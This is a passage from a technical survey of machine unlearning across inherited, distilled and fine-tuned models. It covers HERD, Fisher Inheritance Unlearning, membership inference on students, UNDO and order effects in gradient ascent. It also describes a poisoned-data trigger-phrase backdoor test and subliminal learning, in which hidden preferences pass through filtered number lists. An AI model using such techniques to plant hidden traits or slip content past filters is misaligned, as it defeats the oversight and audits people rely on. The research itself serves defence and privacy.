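Besides the assignment, the test with repeated requests had a problem with initialization. To save time, S K and colleagues started every shard's model from the preliminary model, which had trained on all the images, including those later deleted. Returning to a shard's own checkpoint can't remove the deleted images' influence. The test therefore shows how many models need retraining, but not that the retrained models were free of the deleted data.

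### Editing every descendant at once

In *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) correct ordinary image classifiers whose developers did not prepare for deletion. They draw a model inheritance graph, a lineage graph containing only models. They search it for the earliest models that recognize the data to be removed, and then for all of those models' descendants.

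If the models in the running example were image classifiers, the company would have to retrain B first, then F and G, and then M. Fisher Inheritance Unlearning, Liu and colleagues' method, edits all four at the same time. It relies on Fisher information, which gives each weight a score for how strongly the model's predictions on some data depend on it. Each weight in a descendant gets two scores:

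- a, its importance for the class to be removed, measured in the earliest model
- b, its importance for the descendant's own training data

With the published settings, the program changes a weight only if a is greater than b. It then multiplies the weight by b/a or 0.1, whichever is smaller. For example, if a is 6 and b is 2, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.08. If a is 2 and b is 6, the weight stays at 0.8. When a model descends from several sources, the program uses the highest a among them. The program can correct any model without first correcting its parent, because a comes from the source and the developer can compute b during training.

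After a single class was removed, the edited models never labeled images of that class correctly. Their average accuracy on the other classes was 94.53% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and 79.49% on the larger TinyImageNet. Liu and colleagues measured this on images the models had trained on, where retrained models usually scored close to 100%. Removing more classes sometimes did much more damage. In one chain of models, removing ten classes cut a descendant's accuracy on the rest from 99.72% to 45.46%. The edits took under five seconds, while retraining the chain took over an hour.

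Retrained models also scored 0% on the removed classes, as expected, since a classifier rarely predicts a label that was absent from its training data. It is therefore puzzling that in S K and colleagues' results, IDSISA still labeled 12.3% of cat pictures correctly, and SISA 18.6%, after every cat had been deleted. They compare these scores with the 10% expected from random guessing, but a model that had never trained on cats should score near zero.

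The deleted records can still influence a model that scores 0%, because the method edits only the last layer of the network, which turns the features computed by earlier layers into labels. Weakening the connections to "bear" stops the model from outputting that label, but the earlier layers keep everything they learned from the bear photographs. Developers often reuse an image model by fitting a new last layer for another task, which would discard the edit and keep the earlier layers.

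The method therefore removes a behavior without removing the data behind it, and it has no proof comparable to those for PURGE and IDSISA. Liu and colleagues suggest that different settings could remove individual records, but they tested only whole classes, and a record such as a private letter in a language model's training data has no label of its own to suppress.

### When students teach the content back

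In all the examples so far, influence passes from teacher to student. Ding, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation*, study a system where it also passes back to the teacher. A server holds a large language model, and nearby devices hold smaller ones that train on local data. In each round, the large model answers a set of public prompts, and the small models train on its answers. The small models then answer the prompts, and the large model trains on their answers. If the server corrects only its own model, training on the small models' answers can restore the deleted content.

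Their method, HERD, tracks the residual of each model, meaning the share of the deleted data's effect that remains in it. The residuals change from one round to the next according to

r[t+1] = W r[t],

where r[t] lists the residuals in round t and each entry of the matrix W is the share of one model's residual that another inherits. The diagonal entries are the shares that the models keep. Suppose there is one teacher and one student, and W has the rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.35, 0.7). Then

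teacher's next residual = 0.7 × teacher + 0.2 × student
student's next residual = 0.35 × teacher + 0.7 × student.

If the server fully corrects the teacher but not the student, the teacher regains almost a third of the original effect within three rounds.

| Rounds after correction | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

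After that, both residuals slowly fade. To decide which models to correct, HERD calculates a copy weight for each one. This is the total residual, added up over all models and all later rounds, that results from leaving one unit of residual in that model. The copy weights are

(I − Wᵀ)⁻¹ **1**,

where I is the identity matrix, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and **1** is a column of ones. Here they are 32.5 for the teacher and 25 for the student. The student's 25 consists of its current residual of 1, plus 0.7 × 25 for what it keeps, plus 0.2 × 32.5 for what it passes to the teacher.

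If both models start with a residual of 1, the total is 57.5 without any corrections. Correcting only the teacher reduces it to 25, and correcting only the student reduces it to 32.5. HERD searches for the set of corrections that takes the least work while keeping the total below a chosen limit. The server could meet a limit of 30 by correcting the teacher alone.

That choice is sensitive to errors in W. If the student passes on 0.3 of its residual instead of 0.2, the residuals eventually grow by about 2.4% per round, and the total diverges. The formula then gives negative copy weights, which are meaningless. A share can't exceed 1, so the linear equation must break down at some point. Even so, the content would no longer fade on its own, and the server would have to correct both models or restrict what they exchange.

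In general, the total stays finite only if the spectral radius of W, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. It is about 0.965 in the first case and 1.024 in the second. Ding and colleagues prove that averaging models can't raise the spectral radius to 1 as long as each model loses some of its residual through its own training, but distillation can, because a teacher keeps its residual while passing it to many students. The proof doesn't apply to finished models like F and M. Nobody is training them further, so whatever they contain of the letter stays there until someone corrects them.

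HERD also discards exchanged answers that contain the deleted content. In the example, a perfect filter would set both 0.2 and 0.35 to 0, which lowers the student's copy weight from 25 to about 3.3 and keeps that content out of the corrected teacher. Such a filter wouldn't stop subliminal learning, in which a trait passes between similar models through seemingly unrelated outputs, so HERD adds a term for models of the same family. The server estimates that term, and the rates at which models absorb visible content, by planting canaries early in training.

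### Testing HERD on invented authors

Ding and colleagues tested HERD on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They simulated 50 devices, each holding data on four authors. The server's model had 7 billion parameters, and the devices' models had 1 to 1.5 billion. After ten rounds, one device requested deletion of the data on its four authors.

The tests compared HERD with PURGE, Fisher Inheritance Unlearning and three other methods. SimNPO corrects only the teacher. UNDO, from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), adds noise to each affected model and distills it again from the corrected teacher. The third method, from *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), sends a single correction to every affected model. The table gives the average number of artifacts corrected out of 52, which include the server's cache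 of old answers. The total residual is the sum of the shares remaining in all 52 artifacts over the later rounds.

| Method | Artifacts corrected | Total residual | Correction time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 1 | 171.9 | 20 |
| Fisher Inheritance Unlearning | 34.6 | 26.6 | 228 |
| Wu and colleagues | 34.6 | 17.9 | 230 |
| UNDO | 34.6 | 16.4 | 1,372 |
| HERD | 16.2 | 13.5 | 83 |

HERD left the smallest residual while correcting fewer than half as many artifacts as the methods that corrected every descendant. PURGE left a residual of 43.8 and took 449 seconds. Across this and two other kinds of request, Ding and colleagues report that HERD left 18% to 52% less residual than UNDO and used 6% to 12% as much compute. UNDO is compute-intensive, however. Compared with the method from Wu and colleagues, HERD used 36% to 57% as much compute, a smaller but still clear improvement.

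When the server corrected only the teacher, the teacher relearned deleted material. The effect was largest in a test with poisoned examples, which had taught the models to give a wrong answer whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. After SimNPO corrected the teacher, the share of such prompts that the teacher answered wrongly rose again by 24 percentage points, compared with 5 points with HERD. In the test with four authors, however, the teacher relearned slightly more under HERD than under UNDO.

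These results come from a system that suits the method. Every exchange passes through the server, which records it, and the theory assumes that a correction removes a model's entire residual. The filter can also match invented authors easily because their names and facts are distinctive, but it might miss a paraphrase of the letter.

HERD also reduces privacy. Systems like this normally let people keep their data on their own devices, but a deletion request in HERD must include the data. The person who wrote the letter would have to send it to the server so that the server could search its records for related answers.

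### When the remaining data carry the influence

Retraining every model can also fail if the deleted record has shaped the data that remain. Ding, Huang and Dong (2026), in *When Unlearning Fails*, show this with simulated robots that collect new training examples by acting on what they have learned. In one test, the researchers deleted every example of one task and retrained a 1-billion-parameter model on the rest. The forgotten behavior came back completely, scoring 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A comparison model that had never used the deleted examples, or anything collected under their influence, scored 0.

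MUTE estimates how much the deleted examples influenced the model that collected each later example. It then edits the current model and excludes the most affected later examples or reduces their weight. MUTE also scored 0 in the test where a whole task was deleted. When individual examples were deleted instead, MUTE scored 0.32 and the comparison model scored 0.62. Under the retraining standard, the lower score isn't necessarily better.

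The synthetic dataset S has the same problem. The letter isn't in S, so searching S for it would find nothing to delete. But B generated S after training on the letter, so retraining T on an unchanged S would preserve any influence the letter had on that text. The company would have to regenerate S from a corrected B, or at least find and remove the affected parts.

### Correcting all descendants or only some

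Correcting every descendant doesn't require an estimate of how much of the letter each one contains, but the number of descendants can grow quickly. In the TOFU test, about two thirds of the artifacts were affected after ten rounds. Correcting only some descendants takes less work but knowingly leaves a residual. That may be acceptable when the aim is to keep a harmful behavior rare, but it doesn't give causal exactness, and if W is wrong, the residual could be much larger than planned.

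The methods also differ in who must control the models. PURGE and IDSISA need one operator, or several acting as one, to arrange the training in advance and keep the data and checkpoints. HERD needs a server that has access to every exchange and devices that accept its corrections. Fisher Inheritance Unlearning can run under a central coordinator, or the owners of the source models can publish importance scores for other owners to use.

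The method from Wu and colleagues needs no central operator. The device with the deleted data calculates how the deletion should change the weights, adds noise and broadcasts the result, and every device applies an equal share of it. They prove that the corrected models are hard to distinguish from retrained ones, but only for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Neural networks don't have such losses. In *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025), only the device with the deleted data runs the correction, while the rest continue ordinary training.

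None of these methods lets the company correct adapter A without the outside developer's help. The company could publish importance scores or a correction for others to apply, but the developer could ignore them. Publishing either could also reveal something about the letter's contents, because the company would have to calculate both from the letter.

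## Experiments on what passes from teacher to student

Correcting a student is worthwhile only if it picked up some of the deleted record or behavior from its teacher. Researchers have tested whether this happens by controlling what a teacher learned and then examining its students. A student can pick up records, skills and preferences without training on any text or image that contains them, though the conditions differ.

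### Finding a teacher's records in its student

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used membership inference to test whether distillation protects private data. It had seemed to, because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. They removed near-duplicates from a set of small photographs and split the rest into 30,000 for teachers and 14,725 for students. To guess whether a teacher had trained on a particular photograph, their attack compares the student's output for it with the outputs of two groups of practice students, one whose teachers trained on the photograph and one whose teachers didn't.

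On average, the attack was less accurate on students than on teachers. Even the best possible attack can't be more accurate on the student, since the student is post-processing of the teacher. But the protection was uneven. For 5% of the photographs, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. It fell by less than 5 points for 5% of the records in a dataset of purchases, and by less than 4 points for 5% of those in a dataset of hospital stays. The records that were easiest to detect in the teacher also tended to be the easiest to detect in the student.

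Jagielski and colleagues then studied how information about a teacher's training record reaches the student. For one record, a photograph of a red parrot, they found ten of the student's training images whose labels tended to change when the teacher had trained on the parrot. Using only those labels, they could correctly tell 73% of the time whether the parrot was in the teacher's data, compared with 50% by guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red colors, so training on the parrot made the teacher slightly more likely to label them as birds. Searching the student's data for parrots would therefore have missed most of the evidence.

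Two 2025 papers extended the question to language models. Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, compared 12 published teacher-student pairs and found no consistent difference in overall attack accuracy. In seven of the ten comparisons with a statistically significant difference, the attack did worse on the teacher. They conclude that teachers protect their training records better than students do.

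The evidence for this is weak. Cui and colleagues chose the attack's thresholds at random. With one pair of Llama models, whenever the two attacks gave different results for a text, the attack on the student classified it as a training record and the attack on the teacher didn't. A looser threshold for the student would produce the same pattern. Some of the accuracies are also far below 50%, which isn't evidence of good protection. An attack on DistilBERT was right 5.9% of the time, so reversing its guesses would make it right 94.1% of the time. In that test the training records were books and the other texts came from a web dataset published in 2024, so the attack may have been separating two kinds of writing. Finally, the students may have trained on some of the same data as their teachers, so a record could have reached them directly.

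Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, ran a cleaner test in which they randomly divided 11,000 instructions and their answers, trained the teacher on half and used the other half for distillation. They tested six distillation methods against seven attacks and measured each attack's AUC, the chance that it scores a random training record above a random unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The strongest attack on a GPT-2 teacher with 1.5 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.98. The same attack averaged about 0.68 on that teacher's largest student.

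So some information does get through. But when Zhang and colleagues set the attacks to mistakenly flag 5% of unused records, the attacks flagged an average of only 7.35% of the real training records in that student. Smaller students leaked less. An attack like this could rarely establish with confidence whether a student still carries information from someone's letter.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether students repeat the teacher's training records word for word. The student reproduced as many words as the teacher did in 11.35% of the samples the teacher had memorized. Reproduction was most common in classification and in questions about a supplied passage, which were among the tasks where membership was hardest to detect. Some of these matches may not come from memorization, because a student can copy an answer that appears in the passage.

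### Why fresh outputs reveal more

Checking the probability a model assigns to a record makes sense if the model trained on that text, but less so after on-policy distillation, where the student trains on text it generated.

In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which the teacher also sees a reference answer that the student doesn't. Suppose a record contains a geometry problem and a solution that begins by drawing an unusual extra line. The student tries the problem in its own words, and the teacher, having seen the solution, raises the probability of drawing that line, so the student learns to favor that step. The student may be no more likely than before to reproduce the solution's exact wording, because it was never trained to do so.

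In one mathematics test, an attack based on the reference answers had an AUC of 0.516. Averaging the student's loss over fresh solutions did no better, at 0.502, because most tokens in a solution reveal nothing and training on other problems changes them too. Lu and colleagues therefore trained eight reference models without any of the records under test. At each token of a fresh solution, their attack computes

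gap = log p(target) − log p(highest reference model).

If the target model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the highest of the eight gives it 0.4, the gap is 0.41. Only about 7% of tokens had a positive gap. The attack averages the gaps over eight solutions, giving positive gaps full weight and negative ones little weight.

Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions and programming, this attack had an average AUC of 0.875. The best earlier attack on each student averaged 0.614, but it rose to 0.826 when Lu and colleagues applied it to the same fresh solutions. Most of the improvement therefore came from using fresh solutions rather than from the new scoring method. Hiding the probabilities from the attacker didn't prevent the leak, since an attack using only the student's next words still had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.85.

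Lu and colleagues also tried two defenses on the smallest Qwen3 student: training an adapter instead of all the weights, and training the adapter with differential privacy. The mathematics results show how much each defense reduced the student's performance.

| Training method | Gain on a mathematics test (points) | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 5.00 | 0.916 |
| Adapter | 2.50 | 0.646 |
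| Adapter with differential privacy (ε ≈ 8) | 1.67 | 0.490 |

The teacher was given these records during distillation, and the student was given the problems directly, so the result doesn't show that a student reveals the teacher's earlier training data as clearly. The attack also depends on good reference models. When Lu and colleagues trained them on mathematics problems from a different dataset, the AUC for the same student fell from 0.916 to 0.772. Still, anyone checking a student for a deleted record should examine text it generates freely as well as test it on the record's exact words.

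### Skills the student never practiced

A student can also become competent in whole areas that its own data don't cover. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided photographs in 20 broad classes into five domains. Each domain has the same classes but different members, so the fish might be sharks in one domain and trout in another. They trained a teacher on domains 0 and 1, then distilled it into a student using unlabeled images from either domain 0 alone or domain 0 plus domain 4, which the teacher had never trained on.

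| Images used in distillation | Domain 1 (teacher trained on it) | Domain 2 (neither did) | Domain 3 (neither did) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 0 | 37.80% | 45.30% | 36.90% |
| Domains 0 and 4 | 77.15% | 48.95% | 48.45% |

Adding domain 4 raised the student's accuracy on domain 1 by 39 points, although the student never saw a domain 1 image. Part of this gain could come from having more images, which would help in every domain. But accuracy rose by only 4 and 12 points in the two domains that the teacher hadn't learned, so most of the gain must have come from the teacher's knowledge of domain 1.

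Michel and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images help because the teacher's predictions for them are uncertain. A teacher that assigns nearly all its probability to "fish" reveals little else, but probabilities spread over several classes show which ones it treats as similar, and this reflects everything it has learned. The images still had to be somewhat related. In a test with three teachers in a row, adding bird photographs raised average accuracy from 61.94% to 67.02%, while adding handwritten digits lowered it to 59.78%.

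A student can also lose a skill it gained this way. The same student's accuracy on domain 1 fell from 77.15% to 43.30% after a second teacher, trained on domains 0 and 2, taught it. This doesn't show that the skill was deleted, because nobody checked how quickly the student could recover it. But the experiment does mean that a list of a student's training data is a poor guide to what the student knows. If the company distilled B on public web pages unrelated to the letter, it couldn't conclude from those pages alone that the student had learned nothing from the letter.

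### A love of cats in lists of numbers

The most surprising transfers involve preferences. Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in a 2025 paper, which *Nature* published in 2026, according to the journalist Owen Hughes in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. In their best-known experiment, the teacher is an ordinary model instructed to love a certain animal and then asked to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that has the wrong format or contains anything except numbers and separators. The student is a copy of the same model without the instruction. After fine-tuning on the remaining answers, it names that animal much more often than before.

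Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated this in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), with 10,000 answers per animal and 50 test questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. The filter worked as intended, so the preference must have been in the choice of numbers.

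This usually happens only if the teacher and student start from the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues' theorem helps explain why. Suppose the teacher's training changed those weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the number prompts then change by JΔ, where the matrix J gives the sensitivity of each output to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to match the new outputs, using squared error, its weights change by

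ηJᵀJΔ,

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. It is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the number outputs at all. If Δ was itself a small training step that made the teacher like cats more, the student's step pushes it the same way or, at worst, leaves its liking unchanged.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose its preference for cats is a and its output on number prompts is a + b. Both weights start at 0. Training raises the teacher's a to 1, so its number output also rises to 1. A student from the same base is then trained to match that output. The gradient is the same for both weights, so one step with learning rate η = 0.1 raises each to 0.1. The student's preference for cats increases slightly, although its training never measured that preference.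 If the student came from a different base, whose number output is b − a, the same step would raise b and lower a, reducing its preference for cats.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result, which guarantees the direction of the student's first step but not of later ones, particularly once the teacher has moved far from its starting point. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that the signal weakens when the student matches only a few outputs of a wide network, because those outputs contain little information about how the teacher changed.

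*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examined the later training steps in a small experiment on handwritten digits. The student was trained only to match extra teacher outputs that didn't stand for digits. It still recognized 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, although individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. In 78% of steps, the student's update was slightly aligned with better digit recognition. The average cosine was only 0.0075, so the effect seems to accumulate over many steps that each contribute a little.

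In language models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces the preference to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior. The instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like this kind of vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the students' training numbers, the students gained almost none of the preference. When they removed the instruction and added the vector instead, the students gained the preference. A similar vector formed in the students, and undoing the students' change along that vector removed more than half of the new behavior.

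This also helps explain why the teacher and student need a shared base. A cat vector affects a model's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers to be linked to cats in another model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which the signal was destroyed even within one model by shuffling the numbers within each answer or paraphrasing the data.

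### Is it only an effect of adapters?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, the most common type of adapter. LoRA writes the change to each weight matrix as the product of two narrow matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. The wolf preference was weak at low ranks and strongest at rank 32. At rank 512 it was 10.3%, close to the starting level. When they trained all the weights, the preference disappeared. They propose that a narrow adapter can't reproduce the number patterns directly, so it learns a shortcut that also affects the model's preferences among animals.

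They also found that the preference depended on the wording around the test question. Qwen models normally receive a short opening instruction that gives the model's name. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers left this instruction out. In tests with cats and eagles, switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. When the instruction called the students ChatGPT in both training and testing, they mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers.

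*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* independently found that preferences did not transfer when training changed all the weights. It found the same with plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for every weight, unlike the adaptive methods most developers use.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, dispute both limits. They trained a steering vector to make the teacher produce a chosen phrase, then added that vector, instead of giving an instruction, while the teacher wrote numbers. Students picked up the bias in all four models tested, whereas instructions had worked in only one. The bias still transferred when they trained all the weights, and it transferred with plain gradient descent after a long enough search for good settings. They also cite Feng (2026), who found subliminal learning at every LoRA rank after adjusting the learning rate and the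 amount of data for each rank.

These results don't quite contradict Nief and colleagues. A trained steering vector is a stronger and simpler signal than an instruction, and Feng's result covers adapters, not the training of all weights. Two groups have found no effect with instructed teachers when all the weights are trained, and nobody seems to have replied to them directly. But "artifact" is too strong a word for the phenomenon as a whole, because a strong enough signal can pass to the student without an adapter and the theorem doesn't require one.

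Morgulis and Hewitt's experiments are the closest anyone has come to sending a particular statement this way. Some of their target phrases were whole sentences, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". Training on the numbers made these sentences more probable, though they remained unlikely. This result falls far short of a student reciting a letter that its teacher was trained on. The main risk is to requests for removing a behavior, because a developer might filter every mention of the behavior from the teacher's output and assume that the student hasn't acquired it. HERD's extra term for models of the same family is meant to cover this case.

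### Removing a skill before distillation

Although teachers pass on so much to their students, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that distillation can make removal much more durable, provided the teacher is corrected first and the student starts from random weights.

The experiments used small language models with two skills, one to keep and one to remove. The researchers trained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and aimed to remove the Korean. Another model was meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. For comparison, they trained models called oracles without the unwanted material. They then fine-tuned each model on that material for 500 steps and measured how fast it learned, because a model that relearns much faster than the oracle must have kept some of the unwanted skill.

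In the first experiment, they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned it on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the oracle did. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference came from their starting weights.

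A developer who needs to remove a skill usually has no oracle, so the second experiment instead used a teacher corrected by ordinary unlearning. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to assign equal probability to every token when it reads Korean. This required labels for less than 0.01% of the training data. The correction alone was shallow, and the teacher relearned Korean quickly. A randomly initialized student distilled from this teacher relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data.

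The result depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In the arithmetic test, the teacher unlearned with MaxEnt solved 80% of the problems it was meant to still solve and 1.3% of those it was meant to forget. The teacher unlearned with another method, RMU, solved 62% and 6.8%, and its students resisted relearning less well.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the corrected teacher and repairing it by distillation. This method, UNDO, starts the student from

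(1 − α) × corrected weights + αβ × random noise,

where α sets the amount of damage and β the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212.

Most of the damage at this setting comes from shrinking the weights. The student then learns from the undamaged teacher until it has recovered. The student is identical to the corrected teacher when α = 0, so it relearns the old skill quickly, and it starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. Between these extremes, more damage takes more computation to repair but leaves less of the old skill for fine-tuning to restore. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation.

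### What this means for correcting T

After regenerating S from a corrected B, the company could either continue training the existing T on the new text or train a new student from random weights. Continuing with T takes less compute, and T might soon behave just like a student that had never learned from the letter. But this repeats the mistake of the first Korean experiment, because T would start with whatever it had already learned from the letter. Anyone who fine-tuned T, including the outside developer with adapter A, might bring that back.

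The new student is a better choice, and starting from random weights also makes subliminal transfer from B unlikely. F and G are more exposed because they share B's starting point. If the company fine-tuned either of them on B's output, that model could pick up a trait from text that never mentions that trait. Adapters wouldn't necessarily help. They reduced the leakage of single records in Lu and colleagues' tests, but subliminal learning has appeared most readily with them.

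If the company only suppressed the letter's contents in B, even the new student wouldn't satisfy a strict request to delete the letter, because it wouldn't have causal exactness. Methods like MaxEnt also have a practical problem. They change what a teacher does with the unwanted material itself, whereas the parrot affected labels for other red things. A suppressed B could reveal nothing when asked about the letter and still write slightly different text on other subjects because of it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* measures how fast students relearn broad skills such as Korean, which wouldn't detect such a small effect.

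## Experiments on deletion upstream of a fine-tune

Suppose the company retrains B without the letter and gets a corrected base, B′. F and G still contain whatever they inherited from the old B. The safest way to correct them is to repeat both fine-tunings from B′, but this is expensive, and impossible without the fine-tuning data. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell which fine-tunes need remaking, and for cheaper ways to correct them.

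### Which fine-tunes a deletion affects

In the MIT thesis *When Should Model Updates Propagate?*, Struckman (2025) studied image classifiers fine-tuned to recognize dog breeds or aircraft manufacturers. How much a deletion from the upstream model's data changed a fine-tune depended strongly on how the deleted data related to the fine-tune's task. If language models follow the same pattern, deleting medical records from C would change a medical fine-tune more than deleting a private letter would.

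Struckman wanted to predict, without retraining, which fine-tunes would change. Accuracy, differences between outputs, and simple similarity between embeddings (the lists of numbers a network computes for each image before choosing a label) did not predict this adequately.

Tests of a base model might miss damage that deletion does to models fine-tuned from it. Suppose a base model labels every dog photograph "dog". Deleting some photographs of terriers might leave all those labels correct and equally confident, while making the embeddings of terriers and spaniels harder to tell apart. The base model's scores would stay the same, but a breed classifier built on it would get worse. An average similarity between old and new embeddings could also hide the problem if most other images' embeddings hardly moved.

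Struckman's measure describes all the embeddings together as a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and uses this to calculate how far the distribution has shifted. It was highly accurate at identifying which deletions required downstream retraining, and it missed few of them.

This could save a lot of computation when the aim is to keep fine-tunes working. It protects the letter's author less, because a medical model might answer medical questions equally well with or without the letter and still reveal the author's name.

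An upstream choice can also affect a fine-tune that doesn't inherit it. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues studied this in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) using fairness penalties, which developers add to training to make a model's predictions depend less on some attribute. Their models classified photographs as land birds or water birds, and the attribute was the background, since water birds usually appear on water. They trained base models with penalties of different kinds and strengths, fine-tuned the last layer of each with further penalties, and compared more than 10,000 fine-tunes.

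The fine-tunes didn't reliably inherit the base model's fairness. But the stronger the penalty on the base model, the more accuracy its fine-tunes lost for a given level of fairness. The base model's penalty affected this trade-off more than the fine-tune's own penalty did.

Hopkins and colleagues also give a theorem that helps explain this. It treats a fine-tune as a new set of weights, r, on features that the base model computes, and states that

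(ε_v/ε_p) × C₁ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × C₂.

Here ε_p and ε_v measure how much the predictions of the base model and the fine-tune, respectively, depend on the attribute the base model's developer cared about. η_v measures how much the fine-tune's predictions depend on a second attribute that the fine-tune's developer cares about. C₁ and C₂ depend on the features and the types of penalty. A developer can undo the base model's fairness, which raises ε_v, but this requires larger weights, which raise η_v.

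Suppose the base model has a single feature that changes by 0.1 with the background and by 0.2 with the lighting. To make its prediction change by 0.5 with the background, the fine-tune has to multiply the feature by 5, which also makes the prediction change by 1.0 with the lighting.

The experiment used a fairness penalty rather than a deletion, and the fine-tunes had little freedom to change because only their last layer was trained. Still, testing them only for the base model's fairness would not have revealed the lost accuracy.

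### Running the same unlearning on every fine-tune

If F does need correcting, the company could run an unlearning algorithm on F itself. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. The simplest local method is gradient ascent, which reverses the direction of the training updates to make the forget set less probable. Local methods are popular because they don't need the rest of the training data. But when a model has been trained in several stages, the outcome of local unlearning depends on the order of those stages.

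The earlier example model is a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway to each training record. Training on 12 and then 4 gives 5, while training on 4 and then 12 gives 7. Deleting the 4 and retraining on 12 alone gives 6 in both cases. Gradient ascent pushes the model away from 4, for example by increasing the distance by 20% at each step.

| Steps of gradient ascent | Trained on 12, then 4 | Trained on 4, then 12 |
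|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 5.20 | 7.60 |
| 4 | 6.07 | 10.22 |
| 10 | 10.19 | 22.58 |

The first model reaches the right answer after about four steps and then overshoots it. The second starts on the wrong side of it and never reaches it. An algorithm that isn't given the order can't distinguish the two cases.

Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression with more weights than it needs. Let X and y be the inputs and answers of the k records in the forget set. Each step of gradient ascent adds

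(2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

to a model's weights θ, where η sets the size of the step. If two models have the same data but a different order of stages, subtracting one update from the other cancels y. The difference Δ between their weights therefore grows according to

Δ[t] = (I + (2η/k) XᵀX)ᵗ Δ[0].

Any part of the initial difference that affects predictions on the forget set grows exponentially, so the two models can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

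The unlearned models produced by different orders of stages keep moving apart as unlearning continues, while the distance between their retrained counterparts is fixed. So even if each unlearned model is compared with the retrained model for its own order, they can't all stay close to their targets in the long run. They might over a few steps, which is all that developers normally use, since long runs of gradient ascent ruin a model anyway.

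In experiments on short runs, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each of five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, training on the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other datasets in a fixed order. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler local methods, NPO and SimNPO. The table shows how far the average log probability of a standard refusal and 20 rephrasings fell in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

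| Position of the refusals in training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals came last. In the two largest models, the side effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy also differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

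In another test, a 3-billion-parameter model learned two wordings of the same unsafe answer, and the researchers unlearned one of them. Both wordings became improbable with two of the six training orders, but only the targeted wording did with the other four. Someone who checked only the exact text of a deleted letter could therefore miss that the model is still likely to produce a paraphrase of it.

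Yu and colleagues didn't compare these models with retrained ones, so the experiments don't show how far each was from its target, but they show that settings tuned on one model can be wrong for another with the same training data. If the company found a good number of steps for B, it couldn't assume that number would suit F, where a stage of training came after the letter.

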